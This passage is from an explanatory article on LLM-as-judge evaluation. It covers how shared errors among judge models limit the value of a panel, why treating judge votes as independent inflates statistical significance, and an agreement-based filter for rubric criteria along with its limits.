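independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

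The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member was right on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli used the correct labels to identify the best judge. An evaluator without labels couldn't do this, so a panel may still be safer than picking one judge blindly. Human annotators also often disagree on the questions used, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. However, the panel was also worth only about two judges on a separate test with pairs of answers.

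In Kohli's panel, giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. There was little to gain from weighting because the judges had similar error rates, from 28% to 36%. Weighting helped more in Weaver, where the verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points.

Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferences:

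| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. The mixed panel provided the most independent information but was less accurate than the three leading models, because a simple majority counts weak and strong judges' votes equally. On another dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

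Mistakes in the benchmark's labels could explain part of the high correlation between judges' errors, because every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong when the label is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three judges, each with a measured accuracy of 92%, made otherwise unrelated errors, the measured correlation between their errors would still be about 0.43.

Shared errors also affect tests of whether one model beats another. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, treating the results as 1,000 independent votes exaggerates the evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only when they treated the votes as independent. Treating each pair of answers as one observation avoids this problem.

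### Keeping the criteria on which judges agree

Agreement between judges can also help an evaluator choose what to ask them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, start with a large pool of criteria that a language model has written for each task. They have several judges apply each criterion to many answers and calculate

(1 + number of answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + total number of answers).

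This is the posterior mean of the agreement rate under a uniform prior. With a threshold of 0.80, the method keeps a criterion on which the judges agree for 17 of 20 answers, since it scores 0.82, but drops one on which they agree for 16, since it scores 0.77. The method needs no human labels, but it requires at least three judges to be informative.

On a set of legal tasks that humans had also graded, the filter raised agreement between the judges' majority vote and the human labels from a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. This gain applies only to the criteria the filter kept. The judges haven't become more accurate, and the new score may measure something narrower. The filter is likely to keep a criterion such as "cites the relevant law" but may drop "weighs the arguments soundly", even if that matters more to the client.

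Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. On the legal tasks, they marked 56% to 63% of the criteria as met, compared with 47% for the humans, and the filter didn't fully remove this leniency. How consistently the judges applied a criterion correlated only weakly (0.13) with how well they matched the humans on it. On financial tasks, where the reference labels came from language models, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.56. A filter based on agreement between models therefore predicts agreement with another model much better than it predicts agreement with a human.
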